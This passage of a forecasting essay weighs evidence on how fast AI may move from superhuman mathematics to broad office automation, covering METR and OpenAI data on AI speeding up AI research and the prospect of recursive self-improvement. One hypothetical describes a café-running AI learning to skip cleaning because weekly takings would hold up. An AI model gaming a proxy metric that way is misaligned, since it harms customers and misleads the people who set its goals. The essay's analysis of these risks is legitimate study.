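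Forecasters can also easily count the same evidence several times. With the first set of numbers, superhuman mathematics triples the odds of near automation. Tripling them separately for Navier–Stokes, the October release and the Riemann hypothesis would raise the forecast from 20% to 87%. But the first two results made the third less surprising, so it deserved a smaller update. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) mostly didn't update on the Riemann proof for this reason, although its timing surprised him.

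The calculation leaves out the date of the breakthrough. Hilton expected vastly superhuman mathematics in 2029–2033, with other work two to five years or more behind. If AI meets his definition in 2027 and the lag is a fixed delay, broad automation could come in 2029–2032. If the date for other work doesn't depend on mathematics, an earlier breakthrough only lengthens the gap. Hilton thinks companies may need years to build ways to collect real-world feedback, and a proof doesn't speed that up. But better general models probably helped with the proof and should help with office work too, so it seems right to move forecasts for other work somewhat earlier.

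### Correcting the trend lines

Many forecasts extrapolate the trend in METR's time horizons or Epoch AI's combined index. A program can score most of the tasks behind both measures. Applying these trends to ordinary jobs assumes that ability at open-ended work grows at the same rate, even if it starts lower. Epoch AI warns that the recent acceleration it measured may not extend to tasks whose correctness is harder to verify.

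Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's list of differences between its original tasks and real ones: a program could score every task, none involved other agents, and very few penalized mistakes. He concludes that the benchmark shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers, which goes too far. A model that can't finish a day's programming with clear tests will probably struggle with a day of vaguer work, so the time horizon is at least a rough upper limit on the length of real tasks it can do.

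A fair correction for real work has to separate a lower starting point from slower growth. If horizons double every *T* months and the horizon on real work is shorter by a factor of *d*, it reaches any given length *T* × log₂ *d* months later. With METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, a horizon ten times shorter delays real work by only about a year. Slower growth matters more because the gap keeps widening.

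OpenAI's data on its own researchers allow a rough estimate of both. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that from March to October 2026 its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's curve to these figures, with 3 and 6 hours as the typical lengths, gives this comparison:

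| | METR's checkable tasks | OpenAI's research tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon, autumn 2026 | Up to 27 hours | About 2 hours 20 minutes |
| Doubling time | 3.6 months | About 5 months |
| Horizon reaches a working month (167 hours) | September 2027 | Spring 2029 |

These numbers give a correction of a little under two years, but they consist of only two success rates at two dates. OpenAI also warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. If they now assign harder tasks, the models have improved faster than the figures suggest. The correction should probably be larger for most office work, since AI researchers work mainly on computers and have the best models.

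The required success rate matters at least as much. Success fell more gradually with task length in October than in March, so the same fit puts the 80% horizon at about 13 minutes in March and only 17 in October. Both horizons are far shorter than any task in the data, but the small increase agrees with the slow growth that Naam found at that success rate.

Even METR's own trend may not continue. *METR Time Horizons*, written before the November update, put growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. A company can increase spending on something tenfold when it is 1% of the budget, but not when it is half. Doubling every 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown hasn't appeared so far.

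The two leading models of November roughly tied on Epoch's index but were 17 points apart on Epoch's own work. A forecaster who uses the index to predict performance in a job should therefore allow for errors at least that large, and preferably check the prediction against hand-graded work.

### AI research as a checkable task

AI research is the main way the gap between mathematics and other work could close quickly, and Hilton deliberately left it out. A model that is superhuman only at checkable work might still help build a successor that is good at everything else.

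Eliezer Yudkowsky reads the Riemann proof as a warning. In a comment quoted by thezvi, he writes that its methods should generalise to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including making AI better at making AI. He compares the proof to a company announcing a million tons of partly enriched uranium. Nobody could build a bomb from it yet, but the same process might soon produce material that is good enough. He also argues that the result is harder to dismiss than earlier ones, which AI might have solved because the problems happened to suit it, because people had named the Riemann hypothesis decades in advance as the thing to watch for.

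The argument is strong if the results of AI research can be tested conclusively, and some can. A program can time a piece of code and confirm that a faster version gives the same output. *Training loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text, is a single number that researchers can compare across runs. But training loss doesn't show whether a model will be useful, and an idea that lowers it in a small model may not lower it in a large one.

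OpenAI's figures for different kinds of research work don't follow this division neatly. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives some of the success rates:

| Research task | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
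| Writing code for running models | 25% |

Agents did worst at writing code for running models, which should be among the easiest of these tasks to check, since researchers can test the code's output and measure its speed. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, where success is much more a matter of taste. The coding tasks may have been harder, or the researchers may have judged summaries more leniently than programs. Either way, you can't tell how well AI does a task now just from knowing that the task is checkable.

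The division fits better for ideas. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that the researchers who ran the first stage of training for GPT-6 Astra credited people with all of its central ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who worked on later training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for both models.

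Staff complained that agents lack research taste. One researcher nevertheless had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

### Twice the pace at Anthropic

The best evidence on how much AI already speeds up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

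That is a large effect, and it surprised people who follow the subject closely. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected AI to speed progress up by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps build the next model.)

However, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement on much of it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development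 Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that publishing the causes would help others go faster. He also agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research and that it was hard to say by how much.

METR's estimate has the same weakness as the trend lines because it relies heavily on an index of easy-to-verify tasks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's own caution that the estimate may overstate the real improvement for this reason. If Anthropic has doubled its pace on mathematics and code but not on judgement, faster AI research has so far widened the gap.

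OpenAI's comparable figure is much smaller. Its frontier models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on an internal version of Epoch's index. That is about 17% faster than Epoch's figure of 14 points a year since late 2024, but the two periods overlap, so the comparison understates any acceleration.

### Compute and judgement as bottlenecks

In response to *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*, Greenblatt questioned Hilton's decision to leave out feedback from automated research. He saw a decent chance that skill at easily checked tasks would transfer well enough to take AI beyond coding and small-scale research. He guessed that fully automating research engineering would make progress about three times faster.

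How much of the work stays slow determines whether that is possible. If AI does a share *s* of the work *k* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole goes

1 / (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*)

times faster. Anthropic staff told METR that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR considered those answers very weak evidence, but they make a useful example. A twelvefold gain on 55% of the work doubles the overall pace. Making the same 55% infinitely fast would raise it only to 2.2 times. To reach Greenblatt's threefold increase, AI has to take over at least two-thirds of the work, and a twelvefold gain would have to cover about 73%.

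People who expect bottlenecks think the remaining share of the work will be hard to automate. Suppose an AI company has 1,000 ideas for improving its next model, of which 10 are good. Nine of the good ideas pass small experiments, but so do 99 of the bad ones, and the company can afford only ten large experiments. If it picks at random among the 108, it will find less than one good idea on average. Agents that produce ten times as many ideas of the same quality don't help, because the company can still test only ten at large scale. Better judgement helps a lot. If 10 bad ideas pass the early screening instead of 99, the ten large experiments will find nearly five good ones on average. More computing power would also help, because the company could run more large experiments.

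Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) describes two limits from OpenAI's September report. Tasks that are hard to automate could slow progress as they take up more of researchers' time, and compute could matter more as other bottlenecks ease. Agents took part in every stage of research, but rarely in high-level planning.

Some evidence points the other way. METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress at Anthropic in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident, because its view had changed several times as it learned more. OpenAI's researchers said they would give up a median of 30% of their team's compute to keep their coding agents for three months, which suggests that compute isn't the only thing holding them back.

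An increase in code also doesn't show how much research has sped up. METR (2026) considered Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If coding and other work contribute equally to research, and the other work hasn't sped up, a common economic model implies that each researcher is √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. That assumes the new code is as good as the old and no more verbose. Researchers would also still have to wait just as long for large experiments to finish.

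### Revenue and the cost of real feedback

Hilton's revenue extrapolation, which reached about 1% of world output by 2033, can now start from a higher figure. The three AI companies' $30.4 billion of annualised revenue at the end of 2025 was about 0.026% of a world economy of roughly $115 trillion. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* reported that Anthropic alone projected $20–26 billion for 2026. Starting from the combined figure, and ignoring growth in the rest of the economy, the dates are:

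| Annual growth in revenue | Reaches 1% of world output | Reaches 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.78-fold (Hilton's rate) | 2032 | 2036 |
| 3-fold | 2029 | 2031 |
| 4.8-fold (the rate in 2025) | 2028 | 2029 |

The last row extrapolates from one exceptional year, and companies rarely keep up such growth once they are large. But even Hilton's rate now reaches 1% a year earlier than he projected.

Revenue is a poor measure of how widely AI can do people's work. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. If 1.9 million people paid for that much, AI revenue would reach 1% of world output. Programmers and researchers could account for all of it while most offices changed very little, so revenue could be high even if the gap is long. Hilton's case for slow automation rests more on the cost of feedback.

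Training on real-world results takes both money and time. If a company trained an AI to run cafés by giving it 10,000 of them for a year, at an average loss of $20,000 each, it would lose $200 million on one round of training. A large AI company could afford that, but ten rounds would take ten years. Training on weekly takings would be faster, but the AI might learn to skip the cleaning, because takings would hold up until the café's reputation suffered. If a four-year lag consists of two years of research and two years of waiting for results like these, doubling the speed of research cuts the lag to three years, and speeding it up further can't cut the lag below two.

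Firms could also reshape the work so that it needs less of this feedback. An accounts department might require every figure in a report to link to an invoice, so that a program can check the total. Hilton expects firms to make many such changes, though perhaps more slowly than AI improves. Murray's *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify* describes an economic model by Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu in which a shortage of checking, rather than of AI output, limits what businesses gain. Firms have so far adopted AI most for work that people can check quickly, such as summaries, images and code. The model also implies that firms able to insure or guarantee AI's work will profit most.

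This route has its own bottleneck, because people learn to check work by doing it when they are junior, and AI is taking over junior work. Catalini warns that using AI to check AI won't solve this if both systems share the same assumptions. A firm under pressure may then skip the checking, and AI would spread through office work without doing it as well as people did.

### What each position predicts for 2027–2030

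Most of these positions agree that AI will keep getting better at mathematics, so another famous proof won't separate them. They differ on other things:

| Position | What it predicts that the others don't | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Hilton's gap of several years | Formal domains go far beyond people while AI still does worse at most office jobs in 2030, even with steady investment | AI matches employees on most hand-graded office work by 2028 |
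| Fast feedback (Yudkowsky) | Success at testable AI research produces models that then improve abruptly at untested work, too | AI runs most testable research for a year or more and open-ended work barely speeds up |
| Partial automation of research (Greenblatt) | Automated engineering makes AI progress about three times faster while people still choose the directions | Engineering is fully automated and progress stays near its present pace |
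| Bottlenecks in compute and judgement | The acceleration levels off even as agents write more code and propose more ideas | Progress keeps accelerating without a matching increase in compute or better human choices |
| Broad transfer (Lovre) | Training on mathematics directly improves open-ended work, with little special training for it | Stronger mathematicians are no better at such work than other models |
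| Reshaped work (Catalini and colleagues) | Automation follows how easily firms can check a job, even where AI's judgement hasn't improved | Firms automate hard-to-check jobs as quickly as easy ones |

Greenblatt belongs in two of the rows because he also found Hilton's gap plausible. Yudkowsky gave no date for his warning, so it could still prove correct after a few uneventful years.

Benjamin Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. OpenAI is aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028. If either happens and people still have to fix the models' strategy memos a year later, Hilton will have been right about the gap even though his assumption that humans would keep running AI research was wrong.
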